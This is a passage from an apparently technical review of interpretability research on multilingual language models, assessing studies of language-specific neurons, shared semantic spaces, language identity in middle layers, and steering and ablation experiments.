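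| Prompt | Normal | Indonesian neurons amplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names Indonesian | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| "The target language" | 1.1 | 25.0 |

Amplifying the neurons had about the same effect as writing "Indonesian" in the prompt. When the prompt already named the language, amplification added little in most cases, and it often made translations into other languages slightly worse. It failed for Malay when the prompt didn't name the language, perhaps because Malay and Indonesian share so many neurons.

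Their main measure of steering is easier to satisfy. It uses factual sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of Ireland" and checks whether the correct ending in the target language gains probability relative to the correct ending in the original language, which it did in about 92 per cent of cases. Even a small gain counts, and a wrong country in the target language might have gained just as much.

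In Rahmanisa and colleagues' experiments, amplifying another language's neurons changed average scores on a test of regional knowledge by about one point at most. Scores fell more on two tests of everyday reasoning, by 3.4 to 7.2 points for working out what a pronoun refers to and by 1.4 to 6.0 points for picking a likely cause or effect. Steering a model towards another language evidently affects more than its choice of words, although a model that now assigns low probability to the original language may simply be scoring the wording of the options less accurately.

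*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) partly addressed this problem, though it steered with directions in the hidden state instead of neurons. It measured accuracy on 200 school science questions, both over all replies and over only those in a valid format. Comparing the two distinguishes a loss of knowledge from a failure to give the answer in a valid format. Meaning and accuracy could survive moderate steering, but strong steering changed the meaning, broke the format or produced repetitive text.

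The same distinction helps clarify a disagreement about whether activating language neurons improves a model. Gurgurov and colleagues report gains on translation, question answering and sometimes XNLI, whereas Mondal and colleagues report negative results. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the difference to their gentler method and wider range of languages. But they didn't fine-tune their models, and Mistral Nemo's XNLI scores were at chance before they activated any neurons. Llama scored 13 per cent in Urdu, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so many of its replies probably weren't valid labels. Activating almost any language's neurons then raised the Hindi and Urdu scores, which would also happen if activation only made the model answer in the required format more often.

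### Which cross-language tests are missing

Comprehension and writing scores are hard to compare. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) points out in *Reading Without a Reader* that researchers often compute both from the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a comprehension test checks whether the right word is more probable than one wrong word, and a writing test checks whether the right word is the most probable of all. Any model that passes the writing test then also passes the comprehension test, so a model that can write but not read is impossible under these definitions. There is also no common scale for comparing a rise in prediction loss with a drop in accuracy.

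XNLI with a classification head avoids the first difficulty because the label doesn't come from next-token probabilities. A method that uses no answers from the model also avoids it. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment (2026)* used models to predict brain activity in native speakers of English, Chinese and French as they followed a story. Disabling parameters tied to one language mainly weakened the predictions for speakers of that language and left the models' overall multilingual structure largely intact. Language-specific parts therefore affect how a model represents input text, even when it generates no answer. However, brain activity during a story depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and the study disabled sets of parameters rather than neurons selected by LAPE.

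The toy networks showed the need for tests in which the question and answer are in different languages. The table shows how far the neuron studies have gone in running such tests. A is the language whose neurons are turned off.

| Question → answer | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| A → A | Large losses on XQuAD with LAPE neurons, and lower grades for written answers |
| A → label or option | Almost no loss on XNLI, a selective but partial loss on Belebele, and larger, less selective losses with CRANE |
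| A → B | Replies in the forced language, but no systematic check of their content |
| B → A | No test with A's neurons switched off |

In some examples, a model understands a question in language A even with A's neurons turned off and language B's turned on. Tang and colleagues did this to Llama-2 70B with Spanish as A and Chinese as B, then asked in Spanish how to manage time better. Apart from an English "Time" at the start, the model replied in Chinese, with sensible advice about making plans and avoiding distractions. In an example from Gurgurov and colleagues, the question "How are you today?" in German gets a fitting reply in Japanese. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons turned off hold the meaning of Spanish or German. But the questions are easy, and in the larger experiment an automatic classifier checked only which language the replies were in.

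A translation test in both directions would be more informative. If turning off the French neurons impaired only translation from English into French, that would suggest the loss of neurons used to write French. If it impaired only translation from French into English, that would suggest the loss of neurons used to read French or of a separate French store. The translation experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues and by Rahmanisa and colleagues don't provide this comparison because they only amplified neurons. For A → B, the forcing experiment already covers six questions and 420 ordered pairs of languages, and the remaining step is to grade whether the replies answer the questions.

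## Do selective neurons carry meaning into and out of a shared space?

If language-specific neurons carry meaning into and out of a shared space, most of them should be near the start and end of the network. Those near the start should bring the hidden states of translations closer together, and those near the end should move them apart again. Counting the neurons in each layer is enough to check where they are, but checking their effect on the hidden states requires measuring what each neuron adds.

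### Where the neurons sit

Tang and colleagues found roughly the expected pattern when they applied LAPE to Llama-2 70B. The second layer has about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The similarity between translations follows the opposite pattern, rising quickly in the first layers and falling to a low value by the end. Tang and colleagues infer that the bottom layers map every language into a shared space and the top layers turn the result into each language's vocabulary. They also infer that both steps need extra language-specific neurons.

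Their curve shows raw similarity, and unrelated sentences might follow the same curve. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, did compare translations with mismatched sentences, although they looked at neuron activations instead of hidden states. They ran a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters on 100 Bible verses in nine languages. The activations depended more on a verse's meaning and less on its language in the middle layers than in the first and last layers. This alignment by meaning increased during training, as did the model's accuracy on a task in which it read a story in one language and chose between two endings in English.

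But many of the selective neurons in Llama-2 70B are not near the first or last layers. The table groups Tang and colleagues' neuron counts by the stages that Wendler and colleagues saw with the logit lens in the same model. A neuron that belongs to two languages counts twice.

| Layers | What the logit lens showed | Share of all language-specific neurons | Share of Chinese neurons | Share of French neurons |
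| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Nothing sensible | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| 5–40 | Nothing sensible | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word taking over | 29% | 41% | 25% |

The largest group of French neurons, nearly half of them, is in layers 41 to 70, where Wendler and colleagues placed their concept space. These neurons may start preparing French words well before the logit lens can detect them, or they may process the meaning of French text. Tang and colleagues switched off neurons in all layers together, so their ablations don't distinguish between these possibilities.

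### Models with few early neurons

The group near the start is missing from some models. Gurgurov and colleagues found that most LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, were in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks around layers 3–4 and 8–9. Their other models showed a similar pattern. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports few early neurons and many late ones in Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse 8B. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a U shape with both LAPE and its own method, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found language-specific neurons throughout the model.

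BLOOM is the most extreme case. In the 7.1-billion-parameter version, Tang and colleagues' counts of language-specific neurons for six languages add up to about 6,070, but only 27 are in the first 15 of its 30 layers, and none are in the first four. Yet BLOOM passed Wu and colleagues' translation test, so a model can evidently represent translations similarly without early neurons that LAPE identifies as language-specific.

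Zeng and colleagues found the important neurons in the first and last layers of a BLOOM model of the same size. The disagreement must come largely from how the two studies chose neurons. LAPE applies one firing threshold to the whole model, so it may overlook layers where neurons seldom fire. Zeng and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed to the similarity between sentences in the same language, and assigned it to a language if its contribution there was more than two standard deviations above its average across the nine languages.

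This rule ignores the absolute size of the difference. Suppose a neuron contributes 1.01 for Hindi and 1.00 for each of the other eight languages. Its Hindi score is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, the same as if the contributions were 100 and 1. The rule assigned about 42 per cent of BLOOM's neurons to a single language, so many of the early neurons may be only slightly selective.

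Further training can also change where the neurons are. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train OLMo-2 7B to answer the same factual questions correctly in twelve languages. Afterwards, LAPE neurons were in later layers overall, but those for languages in the Latin alphabet had moved earlier, while those for languages such as Arabic and Japanese were more concentrated in the last layers. The researchers warn against concluding that the layers in between had become language-neutral, since they hadn't intervened on any of the neurons.

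### Understanding, solving and writing

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) switched off neurons in one part of the network at a time. They proposed that a model first converts a question into a unified, largely English form, then solves the task, and finally writes the answer in the language of the question. They suggest that while solving the task, the model uses attention to reason in English and feed-forward layers to draw on knowledge from many languages.

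Their definition of a neuron is broader than the one used here and covers any row or column of a parameter matrix, including those in attention. They measured a neuron's importance by how much a layer's output changed without it, and called it language-specific if its importance passed a threshold on every document in a language. The neuron didn't have to be less important for other languages, so this criterion can also select neurons that are important for every language.

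The table shows how switching off language-specific neurons in different layers of Mistral-7B changed each task's score out of 100.

| Task | Neurons off | English | Average of other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | Early layers | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | Middle layers | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | Late layers | −0.7 | −1.0 |
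| School maths (MGSM) | Middle layers | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| General knowledge (X-CSQA) | Middle layers, feed-forward only | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Writing summaries (XLSum) | Late layers | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Disabling the early neurons makes the model worse at answering XQuAD questions about a passage in other languages but hardly any worse in English, as expected if these neurons carry meaning into a shared space. The test is not fully independent, because Zhao and colleagues also used the Chinese version of XQuAD to decide where each stage began and ended.

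Evidence that late neurons turn shared meaning into a particular language is surprisingly weak. Switching them off lowered the summary score for other languages only from 25.8 to 24.3. Switching off the language-specific neurons in every layer lowered the average score on a similar set of languages to 0.21. Either the late neurons contribute little to the conversion by themselves, or the earlier ones can compensate for their loss.

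In the middle layers, the damage to mathematics performance was almost the same in English as in other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in English. But their criterion may have selected neurons that all the languages use. That would fit a shared middle stage but tell us little about language-specific neurons.

The knowledge result is slight evidence against a fully shared middle. Switching off feed-forward neurons in the middle layers lowered scores in languages other than English by 2.4 points and barely affected English, as would be expected if those languages had a separate store of knowledge. In Mistral, the number of language-specific neurons also stayed roughly level through the middle of the network in the feed-forward layers, and fell only in attention. The three-stage account leaves room for language-specific knowledge in the middle layers,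 so it is not a pure hub-and-spoke model.

### How to find a neuron that moves hidden states

Hinata Tezuka and Naoya Inoue test the spoke interpretation more directly in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They select neurons by how each one changes the hidden state, regardless of when it fires. They hypothesize that some neurons move hidden states from a language-specific region into a shared region, and that others move them back out. They study Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three 32-layer models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

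They began by calculating centroids, which are average hidden states, for each layer. For Dutch, they used 1,000 English sentences and their Dutch translations, and took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence:

C(Dutch) = the average hidden state of the Dutch sentences

C(shared) = the average, over all pairs, of the midpoint between the English and the Dutch hidden state

They then gave each neuron a score for how far it turned the hidden state towards a centroid C:

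score = average of [sim(h + A + aᵢvᵢ, C) − sim(h + A, C)]

Here h is the hidden state from the previous layer, A is what attention adds in the current layer, aᵢvᵢ is the contribution of neuron i, and sim is cosine similarity. If adding the neuron's contribution raises the similarity to the centroid from 0.40 to 0.42, averaged over the sentences, the neuron's score is 0.02. A negative score means the neuron turns hidden states away from the centroid.

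Type-1 transfer neurons are the neurons in layers 1 to 20 with the highest scores for the shared centroid, so they should carry a sentence into the shared space. Type-2 neurons are the ones in layers 21 to 32 with the highest scores for the language's own centroid, so they should carry the result back out. Tezuka and Inoue selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for each language, or about 0.2 per cent of a model's neurons. Many Type-1 neurons were in the first few layers and in the middle of the network, while most Type-2 neurons were in the final layer.

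### What happens without the neurons that lead in

A sentence and its translation normally have more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences do. Zeroing the 1,000 Type-1 neurons removed most of this difference, even on sentences that Tezuka and Inoue hadn't used to select the neurons. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Dutch and Italian kept slightly more of the difference than Japanese and Korean did, perhaps because Dutch and Italian hidden states are close to the English ones from the start.

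The models also did worse on MKQA, a set of factual questions translated into many languages. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table covers only questions on which the intact model scored above 0.5. Its average on those questions was between 0.64 and 0.73.

| Model | Neurons off | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
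| Llama-3 8B | Type-1 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Llama-3 8B | Random | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Type-1 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Type-1 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

These neurons matter far more than random ones. Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the models answer badly because the questions no longer reach the shared space. If so, the damage should be greatest for Japanese and Korean, whose hidden states start furthest from that space, but it is smallest for those two languages in all three models.

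The pattern is different on MMLU-ProX, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. In Mistral-7B, the score fell from 17.5 to 7.2 per cent in Japanese, from 15.9 to 4.5 in Korean and from 24.6 to 14.8 in French. The three languages lost about the same number of points, but Japanese and Korean, which are more distant from English, lost a larger share of their original scores. So a language's dependence on Type-1 neurons does not vary consistently with its distance from English.

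In Llama-3 8B, the ablation did so much damage that the results are hard to interpret. The model scored zero on MMLU-ProX in all 14 subjects and all three languages. Even guessing would have earned some points, so the model was probably not producing valid answers. When Tezuka and Inoue asked it for longer texts, it wrote gibberish. At layer 20, the average hidden state for Japanese was almost at right angles to its usual direction (a cosine of −0.02). A model this damaged would lose the similarity between translations regardless of what the ablated neurons normally did.

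Mistral and Aya continued to function, so their losses on MKQA, between 0.05 and 0.28, are better evidence than the dramatic figures from Llama. Their average hidden states kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the originals, and most of Aya's text remained coherent.

### What the shared centroid contains

The average of many midpoints is the midpoint of the averages, so the formula for the shared centroid simplifies to

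C(shared) = ½ C(English) + ½ C(Dutch)

Moving from the Dutch centroid towards the shared one therefore means moving straight towards the English one. Tezuka and Inoue acknowledge that they treat the English region as the shared space, based on earlier research. This means their scores can't provide independent evidence that a shared space exists. If the model had one region for English, another for Dutch and nothing in common between them, the formula would still produce a "shared" centroid halfway between the two.

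The centroid also doesn't depend on which sentences are translations of each other. Pairing every Dutch sentence with the wrong English one would give the same result, because averaging removes whatever is particular to each sentence. A neuron that fires only for the Dutch word for "lemon" and adds the concept of a lemon would carry meaning into the shared space, but it would probably score near zero because it would affect very few sentences. A neuron that makes every Dutch sentence slightly more like typical English would get a high score without carrying any particular meaning.

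The ablation results avoid this circularity. A neuron doesn't score higher for bringing a sentence closer to its own translation, yet translations lost most of their advantage when the neurons were turned off. In Mistral and Aya, where the hidden states stayed close to normal, this suggests that the Type-1 neurons help align meanings, but it doesn't show that they do so for one language in particular.

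### Shared routes in, separate routes out

Tezuka and Inoue measured how closely transfer neurons are tied to a language by calculating a correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether a sentence is in that language. The ratio is 0 if the neuron is equally active on average for that language and the others, and 1 if the language completely determines its activation. The table gives averages for Llama-3 8B.

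| Neurons | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1, top 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Type-1, top 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Type-2, top 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Type-2, top 10 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Most Type-1 neurons are hardly language-specific, though Japanese is a partial exception. Type-2 neurons are more language-specific, especially those that move the hidden state furthest, but the top 1,000 are still only modestly language-specific on average.

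Accordingly, Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000 Type-1 neurons, and even Dutch and Japanese share about 560. For Type-2 neurons, the numbers fall to about 675 and 375.

Switching off one language's neurons while the model reads another shows the same contrast. In Mistral-7B, the average hidden state for Italian had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with its normal value when the Italian Type-1 neurons were off, and 0.86 when the Japanese ones were off. With Type-2 neurons, it mattered more which language's neurons were off. The similarity for Italian was 0.90 with the Italian neurons off and 0.96 with the Japanese ones off. For Japanese, it was 0.75 with the Japanese Type-2 neurons off and 0.96 with the Italian ones off.

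A Type-1 neuron that serves Dutch, Italian and Japanese alike isn't a spoke in Wu and colleagues' sense. It might carry several languages into the hub, or it might do something that all text requires. English questions would help distinguish the two, because a neuron that only brings other languages closer to English should be unnecessary when the question is already in English. But Tezuka and Inoue report no scores for English questions. If the neurons are just as important for English, that could also explain why Dutch and Italian scores fall most on MKQA, since those two languages have the hidden states most similar to English ones.

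The evidence that Type-2 neurons act as writers is stronger. With these neurons off, the hidden states separated by language more slowly in the last layers, and the models sometimes gave a suitable answer in the wrong language. Llama-3 8B, asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline, wrote one in English. Mistral-7B, asked in Italian for a complaint about damaged goods, wrote a suitable one in English, and Aya answered a Japanese question about the causes of climate change in Chinese. Removing writer A from the toy networks had a similar effect and left the A-to-B task intact.

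These are chosen examples, however. Tezuka and Inoue read 50 texts per language themselves, using machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. They don't say how many of the answers changed language. Many of Llama's texts were gibberish in this condition too.

A different kind of evidence also suggests that a model can fail to turn shared meaning into a particular language even when the earlier steps work. Von Rad and colleagues tracked how highly OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct answer at each layer. On a Spanish question whose answer was London, the English word "London" ranked highly in the later layers while "Londres" stayed low, so the model had found the fact but couldn't put it into Spanish. After the reinforcement learning, "Londres" overtook "London". This doesn't identify the neurons responsible, but it is hard to explain if the model lacked the knowledge in Spanish.

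Tezuka and Inoue offer a simple explanation for the difference between the two types. One neuron can help move several languages into the shared space because they all have the same destination, but each language needs its own direction on the way out. This would also explain why selective neurons are common in the late layers of nearly every model, while the early group is large in Llama-2 70B and almost absent from BLOOM.

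The function of the early selective neurons remains unclear. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies are Type-2 neurons, because the two groups are in similar layers and both respond to language. They don't count how many neurons are in both groups, and Type-2 neurons can't account for the 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer of Llama-2 70B. Those may assemble word fragments or recognise a script, which would be a very basic form of input processing.

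## Does language identity disappear in the middle layers?

Spanish and Portuguese are a good test of the claim that a model's middle layers carry no information about which language the input is in. Up to 85 per cent of their vocabulary is related, so if any two languages merge inside a model, these two should. Martins and Dunn found that they stay separate in all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model.

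### Portuguese and Spanish stay apart

The researchers took 400,000 sentences from debates in the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens into one vector, then averaged each language's vectors to find its centre. At layer 8, 99.7 per cent of the Portuguese sentences, 98.4 per cent of the Spanish and 99.1 per cent of the French were nearest their own language's centre. If the hidden states did not depend on language, a Spanish sentence would be about as close to the French centre as to the Spanish one. The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5 per cent, for Spanish at layer 2. In transcripts of TED talks, the figures for layer 8 were between 96 and 98 per cent.

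Martins and Dunn also collected 70 sentences that read the same in Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In ten of the 13 layers from layer 4 onwards, most of these sentences were nearest the Spanish centre, which the researchers interpret as a lean towards Spanish. At layer 8, however, 77 per cent were nearest the Portuguese centre. At layer 15, every test sentence was nearest the French centre, including those with a clearly Spanish or Portuguese context. The distances evidently reflect something besides language, perhaps the difference between short news sentences and parliamentary speeches, so the evidence for a lean is weak.

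In a more informative test, the researchers put an unambiguous sentence before each ambiguous one and measured only the hidden states of the ambiguous part. In their examples, the Spanish opening ("No hay escapatoria") and the French one ("Il n'y a aucune issue") both mean "There's no way out". At layer 8, 98.6 per cent of the ambiguous sentences were nearest the Spanish centre after the Spanish opening, and all of them were nearest the French centre after the French one. Without an opening, none were nearest the French centre. The ambiguous sentences were identical and the openings had the same meaning, so by the middle layers the model had carried the language of the context into these hidden states. At layer 1, the French opening had this effect on only 15.5 per cent of sentences, probably because attention had had only one layer in which to bring in the context.

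Finally, Martins and Dunn trained a simple classifier to identify more than 200 languages from the sentence vectors. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed sentences and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Script made the task easier for some languages. Thai, the only language in the data with its script, scored at least 0.99, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. But script can't explain the scores for Spanish and Portuguese, which both use the Latin alphabet and never scored below 0.93.

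Larger models keep this information too. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that simple classifiers identified the language with more than 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14 of 32 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At least in these models, the middle layers therefore still carry information about language identity.

It is less clear how much language information a single token holds, because averaging over a sentence combines many weak signals. These experiments also don't show that the model uses the information. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so whatever an early layer put there stays until a later layer cancels it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that a linear formula could predict the activity of language features in late layers from features in early ones. The middle layers might therefore pass language information along without using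 it.

### Why translations can still match

An invented two-dimensional example shows how sentences can cluster by language and still pass Wu and colleagues' relative test. The x-axis represents language and the y-axis represents meaning. Spanish sentences have x = 3 and Portuguese sentences have x = −3, while y is 1 for one meaning and −1 for another. The language centres are therefore at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Every sentence is 1 from its own language's centre and 6.08 from the other, so the sentences cluster by language. The table compares the Spanish sentence at (3, 1) with the other three sentences.

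| Compared with | Position | Distance | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its Portuguese translation | (−3, 1) | 6.00 | −0.8 |
| An unrelated Portuguese sentence | (−3, −1) | 6.32 | −1.0 |
| An unrelated Spanish sentence | (3, −1) | 2.00 | 0.8 |

The sentence passes the relative test because it is closer to its translation than to the unrelated Portuguese sentence. But it is even closer to an unrelated Spanish sentence, a comparison the test doesn't include, so the claim that no trace of language identity remains is false here.

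Martins and Dunn go further and call language "the major factor organizing the embedding space". Their centre test can't establish this because the three sets of sentences have the same content. The centres therefore differ only by language, and the test can't measure how much meaning matters. Suppose we change the example so that x is 0.1 or −0.1 and y is 10 or −10. Translations are now only 0.2 apart, and unrelated sentences in the same language are 20 apart, so meaning clearly dominates. Yet every sentence is still closer to its own language's centre, at a distance of 10, than to the other language's centre, at 10.002. A score of 99 per cent shows that language is detectable, but not how much of the hidden state it accounts for.

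### Subtracting a language's average

If real hidden states resembled the example, subtracting each language's average would make translations coincide, just as (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become (0, 1). In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this subtraction on image descriptions in English and ten other languages. They calculated the averages from one set of descriptions and tested the result on another 2,061. The table compares English with the other ten.

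| Model | Language averages | Similarity of translations | Similarity of mismatched pairs | Correct translation ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Left in | 0.775 | 0.565 | 97.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Subtracted | 0.648 | 0.001 | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Left in | 0.895 | 0.793 | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Subtracted | 0.689 | 0.001 | 99.97% |

The last column is a strict version of the relative test, because the correct translation has to score higher than every other description in that language. Both models nearly always passed it even before the subtraction. But matching descriptions shared an image as well as a meaning, so part of their similarity may come from the image.

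The similarity of mismatched pairs fell to almost zero partly because each language's average was subtracted. Once each language's average is zero, the dot products over all possible pairs must also average zero. Subtracting a single average for all languages would also remove whatever the hidden states have in common, so the wider gap between translations and mismatched pairs isn't entirely due to removing language identity. The more useful result is that translations kept a similarity of 0.65 to 0.69.

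*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) supports the picture of languages as similar shapes in different places. It examined 88 languages in XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words, and found the directions in which each language's hidden states varied most. After the averages were subtracted, these directions were very similar between languages in layers 6 to 11, typically differing by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees. However, the language-neutral directions it identified encoded a token's position and part of speech, which is not the same as meaning.

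A constant shift doesn't account for every difference between languages. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue plotted the hidden states of equivalent questions in five languages. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout the network, while Japanese and Korean moved closer to it in the middle layers but didn't fully join it. Subtracting each language's average should remove a constant shift, but in Zheng and colleagues' results for InternVL, similarity to English still varied afterward, from 0.72 for French to 0.62 for Japanese, 0.61 for Korean and 0.56 for Hindi. Poorer translations or the model's weaker grasp of some languages could explain the lower scores, but the model may also encode meaning slightly differently in each language.

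Language identity also takes up more than a few directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used maths problems in eleven languages to find the ten main directions in which the languages' average hidden states differed. They then removed these directions from the hidden states for a second set of problems. In three of the four models, a classifier trained on the original states identified the language of the edited states only 24 to 36 per cent of the time. But a new classifier trained on the edited states was more than 99.7 per cent accurate in all four models. At the middle layer where they captured least, the ten directions accounted for only 24 to 45 per cent of the difference between a problem and its translation.

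### Can a model change language and keep the meaning?

Language could be spread over many directions and still be separable from meaning, as long as none of those directions affected meaning. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a causal definition, under which two properties are separable if changing one leaves the other unchanged. Testing this requires intervening on the hidden states.

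In the "book" and "lemon" experiments by Dumas and colleagues, copying hidden states could change either the language of the answer or its concept without changing the other. Only the language changed when the concept hadn't yet reached the copied state, and only the concept changed when the copied states came from the word to be translated rather than the end of the prompt. The experiments therefore show that a model holds language and concept in different places, or at different stages, but not that a single hidden state keeps them in separate directions.

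Their averaging experiment comes closer, because the states at the word carry both its meaning and its language. Suppose each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part gᵢ. The average over five languages is then

(1/5) × [(c + g₁) + … + (c + g₅)] = c + (1/5) × (g₁ + … + g₅)

Averaging preserves the whole concept while blending the languages, which fits the improvement in translation. Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. Llama-2 7B's definitions were about as close to the real ones as when it was given the word directly, or slightly closer. The averaged states evidently contained enough of the concept for the model to define it.

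Zheng and colleagues manipulated language in the same hidden states that carried the content. They asked InternVL to describe 200 images in each of Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. At every layer from 14 to 27, they added a vector pointing from the average hidden state for that language towards the average for English. Its length was 5 per cent of that of the average state. Every reply was in English. They then kept this shift and added another in the opposite direction at layers 29 to 39. The table shows the share of objects in the images that the replies mentioned.

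| Intervention | Japanese | Korean | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 44% | 59% |
| Middle layers towards English | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| The same, then late layers away from English | 10% | 5% | 9% |

The first shift changed the language completely but changed the content very little. Counting objects is a crude measure of content, and the researchers had to use an English word list for the English replies. That switch may explain the apparent gain for Korean. Even so, this result is better evidence of separable directions than the word-patching experiments provide.

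The second, late shift restored the original language in 70 per cent of the Japanese replies and all of the others, but most of the content disappeared. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a late correction can't recover information that the model lost or redirected in the middle layers. But the English replies still mentioned more than half of the objects, so much of that information had survived the first shift. The late shift may instead have damaged the model's ability to write, since it was twice as strong as the first, relative to the average state, and more than half of the Vietnamese replies were garbled. Applying the late shift alone would help to test this.

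### Do the middle layers use the language they carry?

Middle layers help determine the language of the answer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had models translate the same sentence in two directions, one that the model handled well and one that it handled badly. They copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they also copied states from runs on other sentences.

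In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from an English good run at around layers 15 and 16 turned most replies into English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. At layer 17, the state from the matching sentence began to improve the content, while states from other sentences did not. Most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24, and the switch often failed. It succeeded in at most 44 per cent of replies for pairs of languages with different scripts, and in only 8 per cent for Ukrainian and Russian. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, English also took effect first, followed by content and then other languages.

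Qian and Scherrer describe English as a default that the model sets before it processes content. But Italian took effect as early as layer 12 of 32 in Dumas and colleagues' experiment, so an early switch isn't unique to English. The order of language and content may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the reverse order. Qian and Scherrer caution that they changed only one position in the prompt, and that a language with no effect there may still be present elsewhere.

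Even after an early switch to English, hidden states can still resemble those for text in other languages. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) identified the language of a hidden state in two ways, by decoding it into words with the logit lens and by finding which language's typical hidden states it most resembled. In models such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, the logit lens still gave a lot of English, while the second method already favoured the languages of the task. This helps to reconcile Wendler and colleagues' English words with Martins and Dunn's separate clusters, because a hidden state can lie among those for Spanish text and still produce an English word when decoded.

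Models may need language information much less for reasoning than for choosing the output language. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) weakened the directions that distinguish languages in the middle layers and strengthened them again near the output. Average scores on school maths problems in eleven languages rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested. They conclude that language information interferes with reasoning. However, removing it near the output made the models less likely to stay in the language of the question.

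Punglia and colleagues suspected that some gains of this kind come from a model switching to a language in which it does better at maths. They tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B and checked both the answer and its language.

| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Best for correct answers | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
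| Best for both | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

When answers also had to be in the right language, the version that produced the most correct answers did worse than the intact model, and only three of the 37 versions did better. The best of those three removed a single direction and gained 1.6 points, but the researchers chose it using the same problems on which they scored it, so the gain may not hold up on other problems.

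These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because Zhao, Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of the intervention for each language, and in most of their models the share of maths answers in the right language stayed level or rose. Both studies suggest that a model can solve maths problems without some of the language information in its middle layers. But they can't show how a model would reason without any of that information, because a newly trained classifier could still identify the language almost perfectly after Punglia and colleagues removed the directions they found.

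## Are there parts that every language depends on?

If a model has a semantic hub, damaging the hub should harm every language, as losing the shared store did in the first toy network. Studies of language-specific neurons can't find parts that every language depends on, because they look for differences between languages. Other researchers have looked for what languages have in common and found neurons, features and weights that models use for many languages. It is harder to show that these parts handle meaning, since any text also requires a lot of processing unrelated to meaning.

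### Neurons that matter in six languages

The most direct search for shared neurons comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*. They examined 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 sentences in each of English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They use the same broad definition of a neuron as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. A neuron is related to a language if removing it changes the output by at least a threshold σ on every sentence x in that language:

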